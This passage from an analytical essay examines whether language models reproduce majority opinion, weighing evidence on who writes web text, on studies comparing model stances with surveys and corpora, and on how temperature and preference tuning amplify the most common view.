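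Pre-training has a similar limitation. Its loss depends only on the words, so 7,000 posts count the same whether 100 people wrote them or 7,000 did.

These studies do not settle whether prolific posters hold different opinions, because toxicity is mostly a matter of tone. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, come closer with evidence from r/politics, a subreddit where every post must link to an article from an approved news outlet. Judged by the outlets' political leanings, 74.4 percent of the links were liberal, while 58.6 percent of active members described themselves as liberal. Most links and most members are on the same side, then, but the links make the majority look much larger than it is. (An outlet's leaning is a rough guide to an article's.)

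The spiral of silence theory holds that people keep quiet when they believe that others disagree with them, which makes their view look rarer and silences more of them. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 58 active members of political subreddits, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and asked them to imagine a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed their opinion. Participants said they would probably post about half the time when they believed that most of the subreddit agreed with them, but only 28 percent of the time when they believed that they were outnumbered. They were also less willing to upvote a comment they agreed with if they thought most members disagreed with it (65 percent, compared with 83 percent otherwise), though this gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors.

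A twofold difference in willingness to post would be enough to explain r/politics. If liberals there were twice as likely to post as everyone else, the 58.6 percent of members who are liberal would write 74 percent of the posts. The match with the observed 74.4 percent is partly luck, since that figure comes from real links, while the twofold difference comes from what a few dozen people said about hypothetical comments. Still, ordinary reluctance to post could plausibly distort a corpus this much without an organized campaign.

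### Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors

Upvotes on Reddit are anonymous, so the best available guide to who votes is a survey of who uses the site. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 US adults, of whom 26 percent said they ever used Reddit, up from 18 percent in 2021. Men, adults under 30 and Democrats were more likely to use it than women, older adults and Republicans. Use also rose with education, from 15 percent of people with a high school education or less to 28 percent of those with some college and about 40 percent of college graduates.

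The people who vote on Reddit are probably a smaller and keener group than the people who use it. Even if every American user voted, a majority of those voters could be as little as 13 percent of American adults.

Wikipedia's editors are even less typical, at least by sex. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), an influential critique of large language models, cites surveys in which 8.8 to 15 percent of editors were women or girls. Those surveys are now more than five years old.

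Demographic gaps like these are a reason to expect differences of opinion, but they don't measure any. Young male graduates presumably agree with everyone else that people should queue at a bus stop, but may disagree with them about what children owe their parents or how bluntly to correct a stranger.

### Majority views and the views of the powerful

Bender and colleagues used the demographics to support a different claim, that web text over-represents hegemonic views. Hegemonic views are those of groups with power, whether or not those groups are numerous. They argue that the same less powerful groups lose representation at each stage between the writing of a text and its inclusion in the corpus.

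Whose writing appears online depends first on internet access, which is better in rich countries and among the young. Harassment then drives some people off the large sites, and moderation can make this worse. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended users who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent them. People who leave may set up their own sites, as some older adults have done with blogs about age discrimination, but few other sites link to these, so a crawler is less likely to find them. Finally, developers filter the collected text. For one widely used corpus, they removed every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. They wanted to exclude pornography and some hate speech, but Bender and colleagues argue that the rule must also have removed pages by and for LGBTQ people, who use some of the same words about themselves.

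The hegemony claim and the majority claim both imply that the norms of a small group with little influence will be under-represented in the corpus, and that a larger corpus will not solve the problem. They differ on large groups with little power and small groups with a lot of it. Most American adults have no college degree, so the majority claim implies that their views dominate popular text, while the hegemony claim implies that graduates' views do. The evidence on participation favours Bender and colleagues' hegemony claim here, as does the finding that GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from richer and better-educated places.

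Bender and colleagues go further and claim that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are over-represented in US and UK English training data, "exceeding their prevalence in the general population". If so, the data would exaggerate views that most people reject, which is nearly the opposite of the majority claim. But they did not measure how common these views are in a corpus or in the public. They cite a count of 63,000 documents from banned subreddits in GPT-2's training data, which shows that such material was present but not that these views were over-represented relative to the population. Reddit's users also lean Democratic, so it is unclear which political views the site would exaggerate.

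The hegemony claim can also be hard to refute, because almost any view that is common in a corpus has some influential supporters, and a critic can call it hegemonic after the fact. A fair test needs a case in which people can identify the powerful group without looking at the text.

### Standard English

Dialect is such a case, because linguists had described which dialects carry prestige long before language models existed. Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is correct and the others are faulty. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, point out that linguists regard all varieties as equally capable of expression. They describe the standard as an idealised variety that no real community speaks. It owes its status to the people associated with it, who for standard American English were middle-class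 white men.

The majority of texts on the internet are in a language that the majority of people don't speak. Smith and colleagues cite estimates that 60 percent of the text on the internet is in English and that 17 percent of the world's people speak it. They also describe an experiment in which researchers wrote to language models in eight non-standard varieties of English. The replies mostly defaulted to standard American English. They contained at least 84 percent fewer of each variety's distinctive features, and over 96 percent fewer for Jamaican, Singaporean, Scottish and African American English. Native speakers of each variety also judged the replies to be worse than those to standard English, with 16 percent more stereotyping and 22 percent more demeaning content.

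The evidence so far supports the hegemony claim, since the models default to a form of English that owes its status to power and that hardly anyone speaks at home. But people often write differently from how they speak. A Glaswegian who says "I cannae" may well type "I can't" in a job application and expect others to do the same. Standard spelling could therefore be a majority norm for writing even though it reflects how only a minority speak. Smith and colleagues also cite research in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to chatbots that used African American English. These speakers might have disliked a clumsy imitation, thought that a machine should not attempt one, or accepted the standard themselves.

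A norm involves expectation as well as practice, and far more people expect standard English than speak it. Whether it counts as the majority's norm depends on whether one looks at how people speak, how they write, or what they believe is proper. A corpus of text contains direct evidence only of how people write.

### Comparing models with opinion surveys

A more direct way to find out whether models express majority opinion is to ask them the questions that pollsters ask the public. Two projects from 2023 established this method. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from Pew's surveys of Americans. Durmus and colleagues then covered many countries with GlobalOpinionQA. Both teams compared the spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers. By this measure, a model can pick the most popular answer every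 time and still misrepresent the public badly. For example, if 55 percent of people say yes to a yes-or-no question and a model gives yes a probability of 95 percent, 40 points of the model's probability would have to move from yes to no for the two to match.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review these projects and later ones. They report that models tend towards the assumptions of Western, educated and rich societies. When a model is told to answer as a member of some group, its answers become more like that group's, but they often match only the group's average and miss the disagreement within it. Some studies found that the models relied on outsiders' stereotypes of the group.

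Comparisons of this kind cannot show why a model's views differ from the public's. Its training text might differ from public opinion, or its developers might have changed its views afterwards. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* by also measuring the views expressed in the training text.

Xu and colleagues used a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, in which between 1,500 and 2,158 people per case said whether they agreed with the Court's position. One case asked whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court ruled that they could not, and 53.6 percent of respondents agreed, including 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats. Xu and colleagues asked eight models each question in six wordings, five times per wording, and counted how many of each model's 30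 answers agreed with the Court.

They then searched five public training corpora for documents on each case, using the names of the parties and key phrases such as "lethal injection". A language model, Llama 3 70B, rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's position) to 5 (strongly in favour). In a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with those of human readers, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was only a little lower than the correlation of 0.76 between two humans who rated 20 of the documents.

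Only two of the models, both versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo, had been trained on exactly the corpus that the researchers examined, Dolma. Across the 32 cases, the two models' support for the Court correlated with the support expressed in Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. Their correlations with the opinions of the public, Democrats and Republicans were weaker and not statistically significant. A further test confirmed that both models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched Dolma and two similar corpora significantly more closely than they matched any of these groups.

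The results for the other models were less clear. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a corpus resembling its training data and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. An older model, T0, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not match the corpora resembling its training data.

The most useful result for the second premise is in an appendix by Xu and colleagues, who found that the corpora resembled one another in their political leanings but differed from the survey's respondents. Documents in Dolma strongly favoured the ruling that employers may not fire people for being gay, with an average rating of 4.75, and 83 percent of respondents agreed with it. Documents about lethal injection leaned against the ruling that allowed it, with an average rating of 2.25, but 79 percent of respondents supported that ruling.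 In roughly a dozen of the 32 cases, the average document and the majority of respondents were on opposite sides.

Lethal injection is also a problem for the hegemony claim. The Supreme Court and most of the public were on the same side, but the text leaned the other way. This is likely because people write about a practice when they object to it. Campaigners and defence lawyers have reasons to publish on how executions go wrong, while people who are content with the law have little reason to write about it. The same would apply to many everyday norms, which most people follow without defending them in print.

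These numbers have several weaknesses. Some of the ratings are hard to believe. For example, documents about a state prosecutor's demand for Donald Trump's tax records averaged 1.51, which would mean that they overwhelmingly opposed the ruling against him. Llama 3 70B judged every document and was also one of the models tested. If it tends to rate texts in line with its own leanings, and other models share those leanings, the models will appear to match the corpora more closely than they do. With only 32 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a weak link between models and public opinion. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in overall level, so a model could rise and fall with the public from case to case and still be 20 points more liberal on every one. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

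But the mismatch between the corpora and the public does not depend on the models, and it fits what Zhao and colleagues found on r/politics, where the texts exaggerated a real majority. In some of the court cases, the majority view in the texts was not the majority view among the public.

### Which majority

The evidence supports claims about the majority of texts on a specific question in a specific corpus, once someone has counted them. In a few cases, it also supports a limited claim about the majority of people. For example, most links on r/politics lean the same way as most of its active members, so a corpus built from those links would correctly reflect which side that community favors but misstate the size of the majority.

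The evidence does not support claims about the majority of people in any country. Popular text agrees with most of the public on some questions, such as firing gay employees, but nobody can tell which questions those are without a survey, and a survey of Americans would not show what Indians or Nigerians who use the same model think. The second premise, that the majority of texts express the views of the majority of people, is therefore false as a general claim. Popular text expresses the views of people who write and vote online a great deal, who are more often graduates and, on Reddit, more often young men. Bender and colleagues are right that such people tend to have more influence than the average person, though the opponents of lethal injection seem to have been more prolific than influential.

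## Whether a model copies the mix of views in its data

The argument's third premise is that a model copies the mix of views in its training text, whether or not that text represents the public accurately. On this premise, if seven in ten documents support a position, about seven in ten of the model's answers will too. The mathematics of training gives good reason to expect this of an ideal base model, but only if the way people prompt it meets a certain condition.

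### Why the loss is lowest at the true frequencies

Suppose that many passages in a corpus discuss a ban on cars in city centres. After the words "I think the ban is", 70 percent of them continue with "right" and 30 percent with "wrong". If a model gives "right" a probability of *q* and "wrong" the rest, its average cross-entropy loss on these passages is

L(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

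The slope of this curve is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7. The loss falls as *q* rises to 0.7 and increases after that. For example, moving *q* from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.25 on each passage that says "right" and raises it by 1.10 on each passage that says "wrong". Over ten typical passages, seven "right" and three "wrong", the loss falls by 1.76 and rises by 3.30, a net increase of 1.54.

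The same holds for any number of possible continuations. If continuation *i* has frequency *p*ᵢ in the text and the model gives it probability *q*ᵢ, the average loss is

−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

The first sum on the right, the entropy, depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when every *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore copies the whole mixture. If 2 percent of passages call the ban a conspiracy, the model gives that continuation a probability of 2 percent.

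If training rewarded only correct guesses, a model would do best by guessing "right" every time, which would be correct in 70 percent of cases. A model that guessed each view in proportion to its share of the data would be correct in only 58 percent. Cross-entropy keeps the minority view in the model's predictions because it heavily penalises giving that view almost no probability.

The ideal model matches the frequencies of views in training, which can differ from those on the web. If developers train a model once on each of 700 documents supporting the ban and three times on each of 300 opposing it, 700 training examples support the ban and 900 oppose it. The ideal model would then support the ban only 44 percent of the time.

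Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how closely real training approaches this ideal. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In some corpora, all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters then divided their probability almost evenly between right and wrong answers, as in the text, giving the right ones between 49.3 and 50.7 percent. When the errors were random, the right answers got between 54.5 and 56.8 percent.

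Training gave scattered errors less than their share, but it did not favour truth as such. In one exception, a smaller model gave the right answers 55.6 percent with another false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a solution. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. His results concern arithmetic and algebra. If opinions behave similarly, which is only a guess, a minority with one standard argument would keep its share better than a minority whose members all argue differently.

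### What interpolation means

Most prompts do not match any passage in the corpus, so a model has to use similar passages to estimate what comes next. People often call this interpolation, the mathematical term for estimating a value between known ones. If a seedling is 10 centimetres tall in week two and 20 in week four, interpolation gives 15 for week three. An estimate for week ten would be extrapolation, because week ten is outside the known range.

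A language model interpolates probabilities. Suppose 90 percent of passages from village forums and 50 percent from city forums support a car ban, and the corpus has nothing from suburbs. A prompt that reads as if it came from a suburb might get a probability of around 70 percent for support. Each answer the model writes, though, would still either support or oppose the ban.

A model that copies the mix of views in its data gives each view about as often as it appears there, rather than averaging them. If half the writers in a corpus recommend no tip in restaurants and the other half recommend 20 percent, the model will recommend each about half the time. It will rarely recommend the average, 10 percent, because nobody in the corpus did. Describing a base model's output as the average opinion of the internet is therefore misleading.

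The seedling comparison is also loose, because there is no agreed scale for placing one prompt between two others. In the 2020 symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, Amanda Askell described giving GPT-3 examples from "Roish", a language Askell had made up, and GPT-3 continued the pattern correctly. Askell had begun to doubt that anyone can easily separate generalising to a new task from combining things already seen.

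### How the prompt selects a speaker

Askell's example of Sarah and Bob illustrates the condition on the third premise. GPT-3 praised science after Sarah's introduction and disparaged it after Bob's. Askell concluded that GPT-3 lacks "a coherent identity or belief state across contexts", because many different people wrote its training text. After Sarah's introduction, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in passages that begin like hers, even if people like Bob wrote most of the corpus.

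The overall mix of views in a model's answers therefore depends on who is prompting it. Suppose that 60 percent of the passages about the car ban read as if cyclists wrote them, and 90 percent of these support the ban. The other 40 percent read as if drivers wrote them, and 40 percent of these support it. Support in the corpus is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40, or 70 percent. But if only one user in five writes like a cyclist and the rest write like drivers, support in the model's answers will be 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40, or 50 percent, even though the model has copied the rate of support in each group exactly. For its answers to match the corpus as a whole, its prompts would need the same mix of contexts as its training text.

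*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) gives a small example from grammar. "May" can express permission, as in "you may leave", or possibility, as in "it may rain". In a count cited in the study, 83 percent of uses express possibility or something close to it. The models' readings of such words followed how often each meaning appears in general text only when the context gave no clue to the meaning.

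Developers can also build this selection into a model deliberately. The Decoder describes OpinionGPT, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model that researchers at Humboldt University of Berlin tuned on 13 subreddits. In each one, people ask a particular group questions, such as Germans or leftists. The prompt names the subreddit three times, and the answer changes with the name. On stricter gun laws, the "Americans" setting produced the answer that a law-abiding citizen does not need an AK-47, while the "Old People" setting produced one that stressed the right to own guns. The researchers cautioned that "Americans" here means Americans who post on Reddit, or even just those who post on that one subreddit.

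### Political stances in three corpora and their models

On political questions, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised September 2026), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared three families of open models with their training text. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because the three families' corpora do not overlap. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each corpus, and two language models together labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

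| Corpus | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Compared answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

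At least 93 percent of the documents in every corpus were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, and the imbalance was greatest in the post-training data.

Labeling a document left or right does not show which policies it supports, so Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state, and law and order. They scored each corpus on each issue by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by their total, which gives a score from −1 to 1. In RefinedWeb, for example, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, a split of 68 to 32 and a score of 0.36.

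The researchers scored the models on the same scale, using 239 statements from websites that help Europeans choose a party. One statement is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model received 72 versions of every statement, including negated ones, and answered each version 30 times.

The stances of models and corpora were closely related, with an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 between the base version of OLMo 3 and Dolma 3, and 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. After the first stage of post-training, OLMo 3's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the example answers from that stage. The base version already leaned in the same direction as the tuned versions on every issue, which suggests that much of the leaning comes from pre-training. These results agree with Xu and colleagues' findings for older OLMo models on Supreme Court cases.

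The average correlation of 0.88 is uncertain. Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven correlations in the average come from versions of OLMo 3. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because it gave so many invalid answers. Pythia also leaned slightly towards restricting migration, although 54 percent of the documents in the Pile that took a side opposed restriction.

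The corpora's stances on the eight issues were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between corpora. Falcon 2 would therefore probably have matched OLMo 3's corpus about as well as its own, so the study cannot show whether a model copies its own corpus or has the general leaning of English web text.

The classifier also makes errors. In a set of news articles that people had already labelled, it found only 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows. Ceron and colleagues checked the imbalance by counting documents from well-known news outlets, and between 80 and 86 percent of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list, or 79 percent, were left-leaning, so this check adds little.

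For the third premise, the study's most serious limitation, which Xu and colleagues' results share, is that a correlation does not show whether a model leans as strongly as its corpus. If a corpus scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model scored 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although the model would be three times as one-sided as its text. The study is good evidence that models lean the same way as their corpora, but it does not establish that a 70 to 30 split in the corpus stays 70 to 30 in the model. Ceron and colleagues also point out that the link is an association, and that changing the data might not change the model in proportion.

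### Experiments that change the corpus

Researchers can test whether text causes a model's leaning by training identical models on different text. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on each of six collections of posts and replies. The collections came from a forum for amateur stock traders, cryptocurrency subreddits, Reddit discussions of COVID-19, a subreddit opposed to pandemic restrictions, a Christian forum and a Muslim forum. Each had between 1.5 and 2.8 million examples.

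They then prompted the original model and all six copies with sentences about groups of people, and used classifiers to rate how positive and how toxic the replies were. The type and strength of bias differed from one copy to another. The cryptocurrency copy answered "I am poor" with a boast about being rich and told the speaker to stop being poor. Wald and Pfahler picked that example from among the most negative replies, so it is not typical. The classifiers were also unreliable, since one rated a crude insult about women as positive.

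The experiment gives strong evidence of causation because the six copies differed only in the text used to tune them. But it measured attitudes towards groups, not the proportions of views. Wald and Pfahler describe an earlier study by Henderson and others that came closer to measuring proportions. In that study, models trained on Twitter conversations were about as biased as the conversations.

Political text has an effect too. In a 2023 study, Feng and others continued training existing models on partisan news and social media posts. Ceron and colleagues cite it among several studies that shifted a model's political leaning, though only slightly. A small shift is unsurprising when the new text is a tiny fraction of the model's earlier training data.

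*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) controlled the text more tightly by varying how often certain verbs appeared in their conventional form. More examples of the conventional form raised the models' preference for it by 0.73 bits, and fewer examples lowered it by 0.43 bits. The models' preferences hardly changed for other verbs. Adding examples of the unconventional form had a weaker effect than adding conventional ones. This difference could come from how models learn conventions, or from earlier training in which the conventional form was already dominant. The study does not rule out the second explanation.

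A text can also convey a view without stating it. For example, someone who writes "I was mortified when he asked what I earn" implies a rule about salaries. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes tuning ten models on people's reactions to situations, then testing them on 96 situations with six possible replies each. It reports that the models could acquire the underlying beliefs. However, two language models rated the beliefs as partly guessable from the training sentences, even in the half where they were harder to guess, and 17 of the test situations closely resembled ones used in training. If the result holds up, studies that count only explicit support and opposition will miss some of the norms that a corpus transmits.

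None of these experiments tested the third premise directly. To do so, researchers could train identical models on corpora in which 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent of the documents support some position, and count how often each model's answers support it. Krestnikov did something similar with mathematics. His models ranked the false answer above the right one in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed a false rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. These results confirm that frequency matters, but they are rankings, not probabilities, so they don't show that the models matched the frequencies in their data.

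### Models trained only on old text

A more drastic change is to remove everything written after a certain date. If models pick up norms from their training text, a model trained only on old text should express old norms. Several such models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the best known, Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931.

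In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 12 moral questions from old opinion surveys. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence for the models to complete with a verdict and a reason. One question was about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for them both. They collected 25 answers per sentence from each model and took the most common verdict.

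The two models gave opposite answers to 10 of the 12 questions. Talkie described spanking a child who misbehaves as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony. People who chatted with Talkie noticed that its answers supported equality in the abstract but contradicted this when they asked about particular groups. Many writers in its corpus presumably contradicted themselves in the same way.

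Talkie also gave some sign of copying the mix of views in its data. On euthanasia and on the physical punishment of children, its verdicts split between two sides across the 25 answers. The date its answers assume also varies. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when asked who the US president is, Talkie may name Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930, or may say that it is Buchanan and that people expect Lincoln to succeed him. The second answer would have been right in about 1860. The question does not specify a year, so the model can continue text from any decade in its corpus.

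The contrast with GPT-5.5 probably exaggerates how much the text alone matters. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, and for four of them they looked for topics on which opinion had changed a great deal. GPT-5.5 is also a larger model with far more post-training. Of its 300 trial answers, 94 took no side, so the researchers had to force a choice. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a modern twin with the same design and amount of training computation, which would allow a cleaner comparison, but Yakura and colleagues did not use it.

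Talkie's norms are not necessarily those of most people in 1930. Eight of the 12 questions came from Gallup polls, and Talkie's answers matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them, when coin tosses would average four. Those polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some of the mismatches may reflect real changes of opinion. But the written record of the period also over-represents people who could read, write and get published, as Yakura and colleagues point out. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for historical models, adds that a model of old texts may not be a model of the minds of the people who wrote them, and that compressing many documents into one model may reduce the differences between them.

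*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on Classical Chinese from before 1840, and warns that the model reproduces its sources' views of gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, many of which are offensive today. This is the developers' description rather than a measurement.

Post-training can introduce modern influences into a model trained on historical text. Levine and colleagues trained the chat version of Talkie to answer requests using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then improved it with a language model as the judge. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care with TypewriterLM by restricting the answers used for tuning to vocabulary from the historical sources, though answers in that vocabulary can still express modern opinions.

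### A model that can voice every side

One objection to the third premise is that a model has no norms to reproduce if it can argue as either Sarah or Bob. David Chalmers's comparison of GPT-3 to a chameleon suggests the same. On this view, people who complain about the norms in a model's answers are complaining about a character that their own prompts produced.

A base model holds no single position, as the objection says. It has a separate set of probabilities for every context, and none of these sets is more truly its own than the others. But the third premise is about how often a model expresses each view, and a model that can express every view can still express some far more often than others. Many users also give no hint of who they are or which side they want to hear, so the answers they get depend on the model's default frequencies.

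The training corpus also limits the range of views a model can reproduce. OpinionGPT can imitate each group only as it appears on Reddit. Talkie cannot describe norms that arose after 1930, except by chance. Modern models have the opposite difficulty. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that prompting alone did not get the best models of the time to write convincingly as people from an earlier period. Groups that left little text may be just as hard to imitate.

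Quentin Ruyant makes a more radical version of the objection in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, which argues that what a model represents depends on the norms for its proper use. A map of Lisbon, for example, represents Lisbon even if someone tries to navigate Brussels with it. By this standard, a language model represents a class of "appropriate" texts rather than the world or the English language. Its makers define that class when they remove insults, favour pages that resemble Wikipedia and tune the model to be helpful. On this view, talking to a chatbot means taking part in a fiction, and the opinions it expresses are those of a fictional character.

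If Ruyant is right, it is a mistake to take a chatbot's answer as the model's sincere opinion or as a report of what most people think. But his account does not refute the third premise, and it points to a norm that every character shares. Whether the model continues as Sarah or as Bob, it draws on text that its makers considered fit to learn from, and the text they excluded affects both characters.

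## How the commonest view can gain more than its share

The argument's fourth premise is that tuning and use raise the most common view above its share of the training text. An ideal base model that had learned the mixture in the car-ban example exactly would give "right" a probability of 70 percent and "wrong" 30 percent after "I think the ban is". Both the way a program draws words from the model and the way developers tune it can change those probabilities.

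### Sampling temperature

A program that writes with a language model does not have to use the model's own odds. Most programs have a setting called temperature that sharpens or flattens them. If the model gives option *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, a program sampling at temperature *T* picks that option with probability

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) ÷ Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the share of "right" from 70 percent to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100 percent, which is equivalent to always picking the most likely word. The model is the same at every temperature. A person who asks once cannot notice the difference, but of 1,000 people who ask, about 300 will read that the ban is wrong at a temperature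 of 1, about 155 at 0.5, and none at zero.

Many programs also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a set total, often 90 percent. If the model gives "right" a probability of 70 percent, "wrong" 28 percent and "a conspiracy" 2 percent, the first two add up to 98 percent, so the third never appears.

Lowering the temperature is the simplest way to amplify the most common view, and it requires no bias in anyone's judgement. But temperature acts on words, and the most common wording may not express the most common view. Suppose 70 percent of writers support a ban and divide equally between calling it "right", "sensible" and "overdue", while the other 30 percent all call it "wrong". Each supportive word then has a probability of about 23 percent, so "wrong" is the most likely word at 30 percent, even though most writers support the ban.

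| Temperature | Support if each side has one wording | Support if supporters have three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 73% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 52% |
| 0 (likeliest word only) | 100% | 0% |

In the last column, a low temperature amplifies the minority view because everyone who holds it uses the same phrase. It would amplify slogans and stock arguments in the same way.

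Raising the temperature makes a model's output more varied, but it flattens every choice of word, including choices between sense and nonsense. The position paper *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites work in which raising the temperature added more incoherence than novelty. Raising it helps even less when tuning has made a model strongly favour one option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for every option equally often, tuned models gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls. For some prompts, the gap between the favourite and its rival exceeded 14 on the models' logarithmic scale, which means odds of about 1.2 million to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

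### Tuning on comparisons

When developers tune a model on marked pairs of answers, the classic method is to use the marks first to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the version they started with. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the formula for the model that balances the two aims best:

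π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β).

Here π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to request *x*, *r* is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Tuning therefore reweights the starting model's answers. For the car ban, the odds of a supportive answer were 7 to 3 before tuning, and tuning multiplies them by exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂) / β), where *r*₁ is the reward for support and *r*₂ the reward for opposition.

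If the two answers earn equal rewards, the multiplier is 1 and the mixture stays at 70 to 30. Preference tuning of this kind amplifies a view only if answers expressing it earn higher rewards.

Rewards will favour the majority view if the raters are divided 70 to 30 in its favour. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the odds that a rater prefers the first of two answers to be exp(*r*₁ − *r*₂). When 70 raters in 100 prefer the supportive answer, these odds are 7/3. If the model also gave that answer 70 percent of the time before tuning, its odds after tuning are (7/3)^(1 + 1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Support rises to 84 percent with β at 1, 93 percent at 0.5, and 99.99 percent at 0.1, a value that developers do use. The majority view gains because it is more common in both the training text and the ratings,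 and a weaker penalty increases the effect of the ratings.

These figures assume that training runs to completion, but developers normally stop earlier. Raters can also reward an answer that presents both sides or neither. GPT-5.5 often took no side on old survey questions about morals, and such answers reduce the share of every view, including the most common one.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

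Raters might push a model towards common answers without agreeing with them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, as decades of psychology experiments suggest, and that raters therefore mark typical answers as better. They call this typicality bias. As a measure of how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a base model gives it, and they write the reward as

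*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*),

where *r*_true is the answer's real merit, α is the strength of the taste for familiar text, and ε is noise. Putting this reward into the tuning formula produces a factor of exp(α log π_ref / β), which equals π_ref^(α/β). The formula already contains π_ref once, so the result is

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^γ × exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

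Any positive α raises the base probabilities to a power γ greater than one. Among answers of equal merit, this has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and 70 percent again becomes 84 percent. This time the change is inside the model, so a user who sets the temperature to 1 still gets the sharpened probabilities.

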